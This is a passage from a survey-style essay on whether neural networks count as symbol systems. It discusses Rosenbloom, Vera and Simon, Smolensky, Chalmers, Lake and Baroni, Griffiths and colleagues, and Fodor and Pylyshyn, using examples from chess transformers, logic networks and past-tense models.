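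Adjusting the earlier weights requires sending the error backwards through the network, a procedure called backpropagation. Rosenbloom and colleagues had built this into Sigma years before the 2023 paper. They couldn't send errors back along the forward links, because Sigma requires every message on a link to be the same kind of quantity. So they added a second network that runs from output to input, and tied its weights to those of the first. The nodes of this second network would presumably be hybrid symbols too, with errors as metadata in place of activations. Sigma learned to classify irises and handwritten digits with the same accuracy as an ordinary software library, 91.7% and 86.7%, though it was up to about a hundred times slower. This is good evidence that a system of primitive elements with numbers attached can express learning, but it doesn't show whether calling those elements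 symbols explains anything about how the learning works.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A plain feedforward network has rather weak versions of the optional properties. Its designation is declarative at the input and procedural everywhere else, and its composition comes from vectors within a layer and links between layers. Rosenbloom says that other networks, such as convolutional networks and transformers, have additional forms of composition, but he doesn't specify them.

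*Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how two kinds of neural network add compositional structure. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, applies the same feature detectors to every patch of a picture. Each layer then combines its analyses of small patches into analyses of larger ones, so the added structure is spatial. A transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models, keeps a vector for each word of a text. It updates each word's vector with a weighted sum of information from the vectors of other words. The added structure is thus a graph with weighted links between words.

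In Rosenbloom's vocabulary, such a link would be a structure made of two vectors, with a weight as metadata. Each vector is itself a structure made of nodes. The weight depends on the input, unlike the 0.8 between X1 and A, which is the same for every word. A transformer thus builds some of its structure anew for each sentence, which is closer to what Newell and Simon meant by creating expressions. But Smolensky and colleagues point out that the graph disappears once its layer has used it, and that the rest of the network has no access to it. Newell and Simon's expressions stay in memory, where other processes can read and change them.

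Rosenbloom also finds the flexible composition in the output of generative transformers "quite compelling". This composition is in the decoded text. A language model adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next, so the words affect what follows and are no longer epiphenomenal.

One limit he mentions is that no network by 2023 had solved combinatorial board games, such as chess and Go, without explicit search. A search program tries out moves on copies of the board and so composes new positions while it runs. This statement needs updating. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that searches, to estimate the value of 15 billion moves, and trained a transformer to predict the estimates. Without searching, the transformer played at grandmaster level against people, with a rating of 2895 in fast online games.

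Search still helps a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between chess programs, their transformer rated 2299, and Stockfish rated 2711 with the time limit it had used to produce the training data. Leela's value network rated 2418 alone and 2858 with search. The strongest engines, including Stockfish and Leela, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists those two at 3652 and 3444 on a different scale. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which Leela's network, without search, gave a 35.8% probability to a pawn capture and 28.8% to an immediate checkmate, which a one-move search would have found.

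*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests how well a searchless network can recombine what it has learned, as distinct from how strongly it plays. The training data excluded every position in which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens. The transformer still made legal moves in 97.2% of such positions. On boards with up to fifteen knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network had evidently learned how pieces move in a way that carries over to strange boards, but much less about which moves to choose there.

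### Network successes as evidence

Rosenbloom concludes that the successes of neural networks now support both halves of the HSSH, because the networks are hybrid symbol systems rather than counterexamples to the need for symbols. These successes don't support the PSSH, because the nodes lack most of what Newell and Simon required.

Most of these successes belong to convolutional networks and transformers, which the demonstration doesn't cover. They too consist largely of nodes that sum weighted inputs, which is enough to satisfy Rosenbloom's definition of a hybrid symbol system. The omission matters more for the question of what kind of symbol system they are. Rosenbloom grants that the answer depends on the network and that nobody completely understands it yet. The demonstration also doesn't depend on how good the weights are, so a paired-associates network with random weights, which answers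 every word with nonsense, is as much a hybrid symbol system as one that has learned all its pairs.

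## The view that whatever denotes is a symbol

Thirty years before Rosenbloom, Vera and Simon (1993) reached much the same conclusion, that neural networks are symbol systems, in *Situated Action*. Rosenbloom dropped the requirement that a symbol stand for something, whereas Vera and Simon kept it and relaxed almost every other requirement, so that a nerve impulse or a sonar reading could be a symbol as long as it stood for something.

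Vera and Simon were answering the proponents of situated action, a loose family of views on which intelligent behaviour comes from moment-to-moment dealings with the surroundings and needs no internal plans or symbols. These proponents cited certain robots and game-playing programs as evidence. Vera and Simon replied that the robots and programs were already full of symbols. Their reasoning also applies to neural networks, though these were not their main concern.

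### Patterns that denote

For Vera and Simon, symbols are patterns that a system can judge alike or different, behaving differently depending on the result. A pattern becomes a symbol when it can "designate or denote", in much the same sense as in Newell and Simon's definition. The sight of a cat may cause a system to create the symbol CAT in its memory, which denotes the animal and not the word. A motor symbol may denote the act of petting the cat. It doesn't matter what a symbol is made of.

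On this view, many things count as symbols. Vera and Simon regard the information in DNA as symbolic because its symbols have clear denotations. They also write that a symbol "can as readily consist of the activation of a neuron" as of a tiny magnetic field in a computer.

The remark about neurons comes from a discussion of reflexes, in which fixed wiring leads straight from a stimulus to a response. Vera and Simon say we need not think of the connection itself as a symbol. But they see every reason to call the signals at its two ends symbols, because the impulse at one end denotes whatever in the surroundings caused it and the signal at the other denotes a movement. They add that a theorist describing events that take several hundred milliseconds almost has to talk of symbols, but that for events of a few milliseconds the language of neurons may be better. That makes the choice between the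 two descriptions sound like a matter of convenience, which is a weaker claim than that an active neuron is a symbol.

### Robots without a model of the world

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built mobile robots, which he called Creatures, that wandered around offices without any central model of their surroundings. Each robot had several parallel layers of control. In the lowest layer, which prevented collisions, sonar devices produced a map of nearby objects every second. One mechanism checked the map for anything straight ahead and sent a command to halt if it found something. Another added up the sonar readings as if each object were pushing the robot, and turned the robot away from the objects when the total push was large enough. Higher layers made the robot wander and explore, and could override the lower ones.

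Brooks thought that these robots worked on different principles from those of symbolic theory. Vera and Simon called them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", since sensory information becomes symbols, which are processed into motor symbols that lead to behaviour. In their terms, a sonar reading denotes an object at some distance, and the halt command denotes stopping. They noted that the messages between layers were basically numerical, but didn't see this as a problem.

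Vera and Simon's own definition of a symbol system raises another difficulty, because it requires a memory that retains symbols, and they report that the Creatures do not keep information once they have acted on it. So even if the readings are symbols, the robot as a whole hardly meets the definition of a symbol system. Michael Dawson's textbook chapter on the dispute, *Symbols and Situations* (LibreTexts), describes a related objection from Wells, who pointed out in 1996 that Brooks's robots lack the universality that Newell and Simon required.

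Vera and Simon were more convincing about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played an arcade game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi tracked things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", which could be one bee now and another a moment later. Agre and Chapman denied that these were symbols in the traditional sense, because none of them was tied to a fixed object. Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning the words "she" and "that bee" would not be symbols either. For them, a symbol can denote a class of things, even a class whose members depend on the situation.

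Agre objected that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". Similar objections also came from supporters of the symbolic approach. In the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's theory of vision, the mind points at objects without recording any of their features. Dawson explains that Pylyshyn calls this pointing non-representational, whereas by Vera and Simon's standard it is enough to make something a symbol.

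### The network that steered a vehicle

The neural network in the dispute was ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. Dean Pomerleau developed it to steer Navlab, a robot vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned from camera images of the road paired with a human driver's actions, and then steered the vehicle successfully on real roads.

ALVINN was only one part of Navlab, which also had a map, a module that planned routes and another that decided which module was in charge. Vera and Simon quote Pomerleau and two colleagues on why the vehicle needed these other parts. The networks were good at following a road and avoiding obstacles, but they could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. After a turn from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road, the system also had no way to determine that it should switch networks. The three engineers wrote that the networks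 needed a source of symbolic knowledge for this.

Vera and Simon called Navlab as a whole a symbolic system, which is easy to accept because it had a map and a planner. In a footnote, they said only that they believed its neural network, ALVINN, was symbolic, and declined to discuss the matter there. Their treatment of reflexes indicates how they would argue for this. The activations an image produces denote the state of the road, and the output activations denote a movement of the steering wheel. On this view, ALVINN would be an elaborate reflex, and its activations would be symbols for the same reason that nerve impulses are.

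Clancey (1993), in a response also called *Situated Action*, considered Navlab's network a different kind of mechanism from a symbolic program. He wrote that research on situated cognition rejects the hypothesis that structures and processes in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create.

### Symbols and signals

Pomerleau rejected the description of his network, ALVINN. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994, *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*) wrote that Vera and Simon had tried to force it into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and had burst the seams of the PSSH.

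Their objection was that Vera and Simon had stopped distinguishing symbols from signals. In a thermostat, for example, a voltage may rise with the room temperature and switch the heating off above a certain level. The voltage is only a signal, because the thermostat cannot store it or combine it with something else to represent that the room was colder yesterday. Yet it seems to pass Vera and Simon's test, since it stands for the temperature and affects what the thermostat does.

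Touretzky and Pomerleau accepted that a symbol must denote. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* summarises their view as being that anything that denotes is a representation, but a representation is a symbol only if it also has "combinatorial power". Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, had already described symbols as things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations. He applied this to a model by Terry Regier that learned spatial prepositions from cartoon images of an object and a landmark. The trained model outputs 1 when a relation such as "above" holds in the image. Vera and Simon could say that this output denotes the relation, but Touretzky said that the model contains only detectors, not symbols, because it does not specify how "above" combines with anything else.

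He thought networks could have symbols, but he objected to calling a lone detector a symbol. He described the symbols in networks trained by backpropagation as clusters of points in a continuous space of states, or families of similar activation patterns. He thought the symbols in human heads might turn out to be quite unlike the fixed tokens of a computer program.

Touretzky and Pomerleau also argued that the broad definition makes the PSSH trivial. If signals are symbols, they wrote, the sufficiency half is true "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Universality guarantees sufficiency, provided that what brains do can be expressed digitally with enough precision. The necessity half follows about as easily, because every intelligent animal has nerves that carry signals.

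The point about necessity is more damaging, because necessity was the half of the claim that a rival could refute. If a nerve impulse counts as a symbol, no animal could be a counterexample.

Vera and Simon have a defence, because they restated the hypothesis in demanding terms. An intelligent system must handle patterns of arbitrary variety and complexity, build complex structures from them, and store and modify those structures. These requirements are not trivial, since a thermostat fails them. But Brooks's robots and ALVINN on its own seem to fail them too, so the hypothesis keeps its content only if such systems are no longer counted as examples.

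The two had already stated their position on the disputed point when they published a reply to Touretzky and Pomerleau in 1994. Slezak (1994), in *Situated Cognition*, notes that in 1993 they named being patterned and having denotation as the central properties of symbols, an account he finds inadequate. Those properties do not include combinatorial power. In their account, the system has relations for forming symbols into structures, and an individual symbol need not have combinatorial power itself.

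### Berkeley's logic network

Berkeley looked for evidence inside a network trained to judge arguments in logic, which he chose because logic is a standard example of a symbolic task. He, Dawson and three colleagues had published an analysis of the network in 1995, using problems devised by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen.

Each of the 576 problems was a short argument such as "If A then B. A. Therefore B." The first premise joined two letters with the connective "if … then", "or" or "not both … and". There were four letters, and any of them could be negated. The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units, and had to give the type of argument and whether it was valid. Two inputs encoded the connective, leaving three for each of the four places where a letter occurs, which is just enough to encode the letter and whether it is negated.

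After training, the researchers froze the weights, ran all 576 problems through the network again and recorded the activation of every hidden unit. They then plotted each unit's activations along a line, one dot per problem. For many units the dots fell into separate bands. To interpret a band, they looked for what its problems had in common, such as an input that always had the same value, or two inputs that always matched or always differed.

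Hidden unit 8 gave the clearest result:

| Band | Problems | Mean activation | Connective in every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | not both … and |

Each band contains a third of the problems, so the connective alone determines which band a problem falls into. Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector.

Unit 3's bands were less tidy. Its main active band, with a median activation of 0.99, held 86 problems in which the second premise repeats the second letter of the first premise and the conclusion repeats the first letter, as in "If A then C. Not C. Therefore not A." Another band held only 12 problems, which shared this arrangement and several other features, including the connective "or". The largest band, near zero, held 456 problems with nothing in common. Berkeley and his colleagues thought such bands contained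 the problems that the unit's other bands were not sensitive to.

The bands also worked together. Every valid argument of the form "If A then B. A. Therefore B", known as modus ponens, put units 2, 7 and 8 in their B bands and the other seven in their A bands. From the features of these bands the researchers worked out the rule that the network had in effect learned, which nearly matches the textbook rule:

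- The connective is "if … then".
- The first letter of the first premise is the letter of the second premise, and both are negated or neither is.
- The second letter of the first premise is the letter of the conclusion.

The textbook rule also requires that the second letter and the conclusion be either both negated or both not negated. The network did not need this condition because it was trained on a restricted set of problems. Under its rule, it would accept "If A then B. A. Therefore not B."

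Berkeley concludes that the activations of the hidden units are subsymbols in Smolensky's sense, meaning the activities of single units. But unit 8's activations also denote connectives, so they are symbols in Vera and Simon's sense, though they fail Touretzky and Pomerleau's test. Berkeley declines to say which definition is right. He thinks that if Vera and Simon's broad definition is right, the logic network supports a prima facie case that neural networks are symbolic systems.

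He gives too little attention to Vera and Simon's condition that the system itself must compare patterns and act on the result, since here the researchers drew the bands. The means for "or" and "if … then" are only 0.08 apart, so an output unit that receives them over a link with a weight of 1 gets almost the same input in both cases. The network may amplify the difference with a large weight, or it may get the same information from other hidden units. The plot alone doesn't show which.

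### How typical the detector is

The network consisted of value units, whose activation follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Such a unit responds most strongly when its total input is near one particular value, and less when the total is higher or lower. Suppose the curve is e^(−x²), where x is the total, and the weights from the two connective inputs are 0.4 and −1.9. These weights are invented, but they come close to reproducing unit 8:

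- "Not both", with the code 1 0, gives a total of 0.4 and an activation of 0.85.
- "If … then", with the code 1 1, gives −1.5 and 0.11.
- "Or", with the code 0 1, gives −1.9 and 0.03.

A rectifier with these weights would output 0 for both "if … then" and "or", but with other weights it could tell all three connectives apart, so a connective detector doesn't need the bell curve. Berkeley's evidence does depend on the curve. He writes that activations in networks of value units, which use it, often form distinct bands, and that the method of analysis works specifically with such units. His result is therefore little evidence about other kinds of network. In the chess network that Lin and colleagues studied, for instance, human raters found single neurons much harder to make sense of than patterns spread over many neurons.

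Unit 8 is unusual even for a network of value units. Piercey and Dawson called Berkeley's conclusion premature in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999), although Dawson had helped to analyse the logic network. They trained a network with six hidden units to answer 312 questions such as "Who is James's father?" about six families with identical family trees. Two of the hidden units recorded which family the question was about. The other four together picked out a place in the tree.

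When the network is asked who Victoria's father is, one unit's activation falls into a band for questions about either parent of the woman in Victoria's position, and another's falls into a band for questions that ask for a male relative. Neither band stands for the father, and the answer depends on where they overlap. Piercey and Dawson conclude that bands seldom denote what a symbol in a traditional theory would, and that even when they do, the network does not combine them by symbolic operations.

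This is strong evidence against symbols in Touretzky and Pomerleau's sense, but weaker evidence against symbols in Vera and Simon's sense. "Male relative" is an ordinary thing to denote. Other bands are odder, such as one for questions about the husband of one woman, the wife of one man or the brother of another woman. But after the argument over Pengi, Vera and Simon could hardly insist that a symbol denote a class people have a word for.

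### Which parts of a network count

The logic network counts as symbolic on both routes, but its symbols are different on each. The entries for Vera and Simon apply their definition to parts they did not discuss.

| Part of the logic network | Vera and Simon | Rosenbloom |
|---|---|---|
| The two inputs for the connective | one symbol, the pattern of their values | two symbols forming a structure |
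| Hidden unit 8 | three symbols, one per band | one symbol with a varying number attached |
| Hidden unit 3 when near zero | doubtful, since the problems share nothing | the same symbol as at any other activation |
| A link | not a symbol, though the activations at its ends may be | a structure of two symbols that designates multiplying by the weight |
| An output unit | its activation denotes part of the answer | a symbol that designates summing and transforming |

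Vera and Simon's symbols are activations, like Smolensky's subsymbols, whereas Rosenbloom's are the nodes that hold the activations. Vera and Simon's version is closer to ordinary usage, in which the letters on a page are symbols and the places they occupy are not. Rosenbloom's has the advantage of covering every unit, including those whose activations nobody can interpret.

For Rosenbloom, all 27 nodes of the logic network are symbols before training starts. Under Vera and Simon's definition, a symbol for "if … then" appears in unit 8 only once training has made that unit's activation depend on the connective. Finding this symbol took a detailed analysis of the trained network.

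## The view that networks compute below the level of symbols

Vera and Simon considered a hidden unit's activation a symbol whenever it denoted something. Smolensky called it a subsymbol because he thought it lacked both features that make something a symbol. A traditional symbol refers to something people have a concept of, such as a dog, and a program manipulates it whole, for instance by fetching it from memory. A single unit's activation seldom refers to anything so familiar, and the network only multiplies it by weights and adds up the results.

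Smolensky meant this as an account of intuition, in which he included perception, practised movement, fluent speech and most expert skill. He accepted that symbolic programs are good models of people who consciously follow rules, as novices do when they solve physics problems. Symbolic theorists had generally assumed that intuition also consists of following rules, only unconsciously. Smolensky proposed instead that:

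- The state of the intuitive mind at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and the weights determine how the numbers change.
- The concepts we are conscious of are patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.
- A complete and precise description of intuition is generally feasible only in terms of units, not in terms of concepts.

Smolensky made units so unlike words because their operations are so simple. A symbolic program can do almost anything with its symbols, so it can manage with symbols that have simple meanings, like those of words. A network can only add and transform numbers. If each unit stood for a word and each link for the strength of an association, the network might predict how quickly people name words, but it could hardly answer questions. He concluded that the units' meanings had to be complex to make up for their simple operations.

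He offered little evidence that minds work this way. Symbolic programs seemed to him too brittle to match human experts, and writing down experts' knowledge as rules had proved impractical in many fields. He called the preference for networks a hunch and thought a substantial test was probably at least a decade away.

### Rules that hold approximately

Smolensky's example was a network model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tenses. Young children say "went", later switch to "goed" or "wented", and eventually return to "went". One traditional explanation is that children learn the rule "add -ed", which for a while overrides the memorised "went".

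The network contains neither the rule nor the memorised exception, because the same weights produce the past tense of every verb. In an example with invented numbers, the output unit for the ending -ed switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5. When the network has learned only a few verbs, most of them irregular, "go" gives the unit a total of 0.2. Learning many regular verbs increases the weights from sounds they share with "go", so the total rises to 0.9 and the network produces "goed". Further practice strengthens links that respond to the particular combination of sounds in "go", and these contribute −0.7, which brings the total back to 0.2.

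The trained model seems to follow the rule "add -ed, unless the verb is 'go'". But a new verb that sounds a lot like "go" might activate the cancelling links enough to contribute −0.5. Its total would be 0.4, and the model would leave off the -ed that the rule requires. The example shows that a theory can explain the children's errors without assuming that they follow rules, though they may in fact follow rules.

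Smolensky compared the relation between networks and symbolic theories to that between quantum and classical mechanics. On this view, symbolic theories are good approximations in many situations, and the theory of networks should explain when and why.

Smolensky saw that universality could make the dispute look empty, since an ordinary computer can simulate a network and a network can run a symbolic program. He wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for his approach if networks turned out to be merely a way of running symbolic programs that describe thought exactly. But he didn't consider it a defeat that a computer can simulate a network, because the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights, not for dogs or verbs. Rosenbloom's Sigma, which runs networks with one primitive element per unit, would not have troubled him either.

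### How a network could follow rules

People sometimes follow explicit rules, and Smolensky needed to explain how a network could do so. He proposed that a network that understood language could store the sentence "if the light is red, stop" as a pattern of activity. Seeing a red light would recreate part of the pattern, the network's memory would complete it, and the network would carry out the instruction to stop. With practice, the weights would come to produce the action directly, before the network had time to recall the rule.

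In 1988 nobody could build such a network, as Smolensky admitted. Large language models now work in a similar way. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they represent information as vectors and that nothing in their architecture or training explicitly encourages them to represent or manipulate symbols. Yet even GPT-3, an early model, solved school mathematics problems by writing out steps much as a person would.

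The steps a language model writes out are traditional symbols, which the model can reread and combine into new expressions. The model and its text together therefore come close to being a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, even if the model's vectors contain no such symbols.

### Computing and representing

The philosopher David Chalmers made Smolensky's distinction more exact in the course of a reply to John Searle, who had argued that no program could understand anything merely by manipulating symbols. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, distinguished the computational tokens of a system, the atomic objects it computes with, from its representations, the items that carry meaning. ("Token" here has nothing to do with the contrast between types and tokens.)

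Newell and Simon's symbols are both representations and computational tokens, the items that a program manipulates. In a Lisp program, the atom ELEPHANT represents elephants, and the program moves it around whole. In most neural networks, the computational tokens are the nodes and links, but a pattern of activation over many nodes represents an elephant. Chalmers calls a system subsymbolic when it computes at a lower level than it represents.

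| System | Computes with | Represents an elephant by | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp program | atoms | the atom ELEPHANT | symbolic |
| Network with one node per concept | nodes and links | a single node | symbolic |
| Network with distributed representations | nodes and links | a pattern over many nodes | subsymbolic |

The distinction doesn't depend on the type of machine. A network with one node per concept is symbolic, and an ordinary computer that simulates a distributed network is running a subsymbolic model. Some networks are presumably mixed. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has one output node for each possible move, so by Chalmers's test it is symbolic at its output, whatever happens in its inner layers. Berkeley's connective detector is a similar case, but in a hidden layer.

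One objection is that a Lisp program also computes below its symbols, because the computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits. Chalmers replied that the bits always move together, and that the program would run as before if a programmer replaced the string with a different one throughout. In a neural network, however, each node in a distributed pattern has a separate effect on what happens next. Exchanging the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would disrupt the network, just as swapping two codes would make the five-node network give the wrong answers.

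Rosenbloom's minimal symbols are computational tokens in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers describes the nodes and connections of a network as its "elementary indivisible units", which is close to Rosenbloom's definition of a symbol. Chalmers also noticed that some people use "symbol" for any computational token, such as a 0 or 1 on a Turing machine's tape, while others reserve it for tokens that represent. Rosenbloom uses the word in the first sense, and Smolensky reserves it for things that represent.

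Rosenbloom says that nodes are symbols and Smolensky says that they are not, but they may disagree only about the word "symbol". The one clear factual difference concerns the inner layers, where Rosenbloom finds no designated objects and Chalmers expects distributed patterns to represent things. The features that Lin and colleagues extracted from a chess network seem to represent things in this way.

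Chalmers made the subsymbolic view easier to refute by adding a condition that a system is subsymbolic only if nobody can describe it as performing symbolic computation at a higher level. A network whose patterns behaved exactly like Lisp atoms would therefore be symbolic, however many nodes each pattern used. So a network's numerical operations are not enough to show that it is subsymbolic. This is why McCoy's claim that trained networks build symbol structures in their vectors directly challenges the view.

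### Abilities that networks share with people

The main evidence that people think with symbols has long been their ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways (compositionality), produce sentences nobody has said before (productivity), and learn from a few examples because they favour some conclusions over others (inductive bias). *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks now show comparable abilities when researchers hold them to the same standards as people. If so, these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind.

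The closest comparison concerns compositionality. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 people an invented language in which some words named coloured circles and others were functions that repeated or rearranged the circles. After 14 examples, they had to follow 10 new instructions. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had seen.

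Lake and Baroni then gave the same task to a transformer. They had trained it on a long series of similar tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, and they froze its weights before the test. Answers sampled from its probabilities were right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time for longer outputs. Its single best answers were right every time.

The two percentages are so close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. They also reported the most systematic of ten training runs. The perfect score is more informative because it shows that a standard network can learn to apply unfamiliar words correctly in new combinations.

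The experiment doesn't show that people are more like the network than like a symbolic program. A symbolic model with the same human biases built in predicted people's answers just as well (log-likelihood of −357.2, against −358.1 for the network, where closer to zero is better). The network was better at predicting people's guesses about instructions that came with no examples, but it had trained on other participants' guesses.

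As evidence of productivity, Griffiths and colleagues cite a study McCoy and Smolensky co-wrote on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Errors such as "the dog are barking" could also produce novel structures, but the sentences were generally grammatical. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models are less reliable at producing sentences that are true or sensible.

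### Learning from a few examples

Griffiths and colleagues illustrate inductive bias with the string "1,2 -> 3". Someone told that this string is valid might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too because both strings count upwards, or that "3,4 -> 3" is valid because both end in 3. The evidence allows both guesses, so the choice depends on the learner's bias. Symbolic models can have a built-in bias towards simple rules, whereas networks have usually needed far more examples.

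McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to transfer such a bias to a network. They used a symbolic model biased toward simple definitions to generate many artificial languages, and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn a new language from few examples. On 56 new languages, the network learned nearly as efficiently as a symbolic learner. The same network without this preparation needed about ten times as many examples.

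*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) called their conclusion premature, and Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested how far the network's learning extended. In one of the languages, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 A's, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 A's, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The symbolic learner had found the rule, which works for any number of A's.

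This is a serious problem for the claim that the network learns as a symbolic learner does. It also weakens Griffiths and colleagues' case for productivity, because they cite this training method as helping networks handle longer strings. It is less of a problem for Smolensky, who expected rules to describe networks only approximately. Griffiths and colleagues point out that people have limits too, since people struggle with deeply nested sentences.

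Griffiths and colleagues admit several other gaps between networks and people. Misspellings or changes of tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Language models train on trillions of words, while a human learner needs perhaps 10 to 100 million. Models trained on a human-sized amount are much less impressive.

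### Marr's levels

If networks are not symbol systems, we need another explanation of why grammar and logic describe their behaviour so well. Griffiths and colleagues take theirs from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system:

- The computational level is about what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be.
- The algorithmic level is about the representations and processes that the system uses to approximate that solution.
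- The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out these processes.

In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the grammar of the invented language belongs to the computational level. It determines which answers are correct for both the people and the transformer, but this doesn't show that either stores the grammar's rules. Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems are often the right description at the computational level, while networks increasingly provide the account at the algorithmic level.

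The PSSH is a claim about mechanisms, so it belongs mainly to the algorithmic level. Someone could accept that grammar is the best description of the problem a speaker solves and still reject the PSSH.

But the evidence from shared abilities concerns only behaviour, and a network might behave like a symbol system because it has become one. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this, and accept that a better understanding of how networks work could revive the case for symbols at the algorithmic level. Their argument therefore leaves open whether networks use symbols at that level, a question that Smolensky's hypothesis answers.

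### Symbols as aids to thinking

People do much of their thinking in words, so symbols presumably play some part in it. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, propose that symbols are mainly tools for communication, including communication with oneself. In their view, symbols help us explain our thinking and they constrain what we learn, but they are "not the foundation of our thinking".

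Silver and Mitchell distinguish the brain activity that encodes a symbol, such as the written word "peach", from the activity that encodes the concept of a peach. Brain imaging suggests that the first begins earlier. Researchers can detect the length of a written word from brain activity about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appears, and this signal is gone by 300 milliseconds. Activity related to the word's meaning starts to build up at about 150 to 200 milliseconds and is complete at about 400. For a given concept, this later activity is very similar whether the person sees an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture.

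This is good evidence that concepts in the brain are not words. It is weaker evidence that they are not symbols, since the pattern for the concept of a peach might itself be a traditional symbol that the brain combines with others. Silver and Mitchell's examples give symbols a larger role than their slogan suggests. They think we can add two marbles to three by picturing the marbles, but that we work out 1,539 times 20 by manipulating symbols alone. The thinking in that calculation seems to be done with symbols, although Silver and Mitchell would add that patterns of neural activity encode those symbols.

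To show that symbols help learning, Silver and Mitchell describe a network that learned arithmetic from images of handwritten digits. It did better when it also had to output a code for each digit. The most useful code represented 5 as 000011111, with as many 1s as the number itself, and worked better than an arbitrary code with a single 1. Silver and Mitchell say the first code trains the network on the concept of the number. The experiment is therefore better evidence that concepts help learning than that symbols do.

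### Whether the training data supply the symbols

A critic could say that networks have these abilities only because they copy systems that use symbols. Language models train on human language, mathematics and computer code. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned from grammars that a program generated, and McCoy and Griffiths's network learned from languages that a symbolic model produced. Griffiths and colleagues concede that modern networks show these human-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems.

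The objection is weaker against the claim that networks contain no traditional symbols. A network can learn to produce the same answers as a grammar without containing the grammar, just as Rumelhart and McClelland's model produced regular past tenses without containing the rule for them. Symbolic data alone are also not enough to make a network generalise systematically. Griffiths and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data failed to do so. The ability also depends on the network or how it is trained, and Lake and Baroni's network acquired it by being trained on thousands of changing tasks.

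It has more force against the claim that intelligence doesn't need symbols at all. If every network with these abilities got them from what symbol users produced, the PSSH might still be right that symbols are necessary, but only in an intelligent system's history, not in its mechanism. Newell and Simon meant the stronger claim that an intelligent system will itself turn out to be a symbol system.

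People also learn from symbolic systems, including language and school mathematics, so depending on them doesn't set networks apart completely. But children learn to speak without reading computer code. Networks trained on the amount of language a child encounters, or on video recorded from a person's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of training could produce these abilities.

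## The view that thought needs traditional symbols

Griffiths and colleagues argued that human-like abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind, because networks have these abilities too. They were responding to an argument best known from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, held that only symbols with parts can explain certain features of thought. They concluded that a network either lacks such symbols and fails as a theory of the mind, or has them and is a way of building a symbol system.

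### Systematicity and productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part. The rule also works on longer expressions, so "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" yields "A or B or C". The other machine is a network in which a node that stands for "A and B" excites a node that stands for "A". Neither node is part of the other, and inferring C from "C and D" requires separate nodes and another link.

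Their argument about minds runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Thought is productive. Given enough time and memory, there is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have.
3. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, such as JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL, we should expect both of these facts.
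4. If each thought is a single representation without parts, systematicity is a mystery, because nothing connects the two thoughts about John and the girl.
5. So mental representations have parts, and the mind is a symbol system.
6. A network without such representations is therefore a wrong theory of thought, and a network with them merely implements a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the mind's system of structured symbols a language of thought. As *Systematicity redux* explains, a network theory is a real alternative only if it accounts for systematicity without implementing a language of thought.

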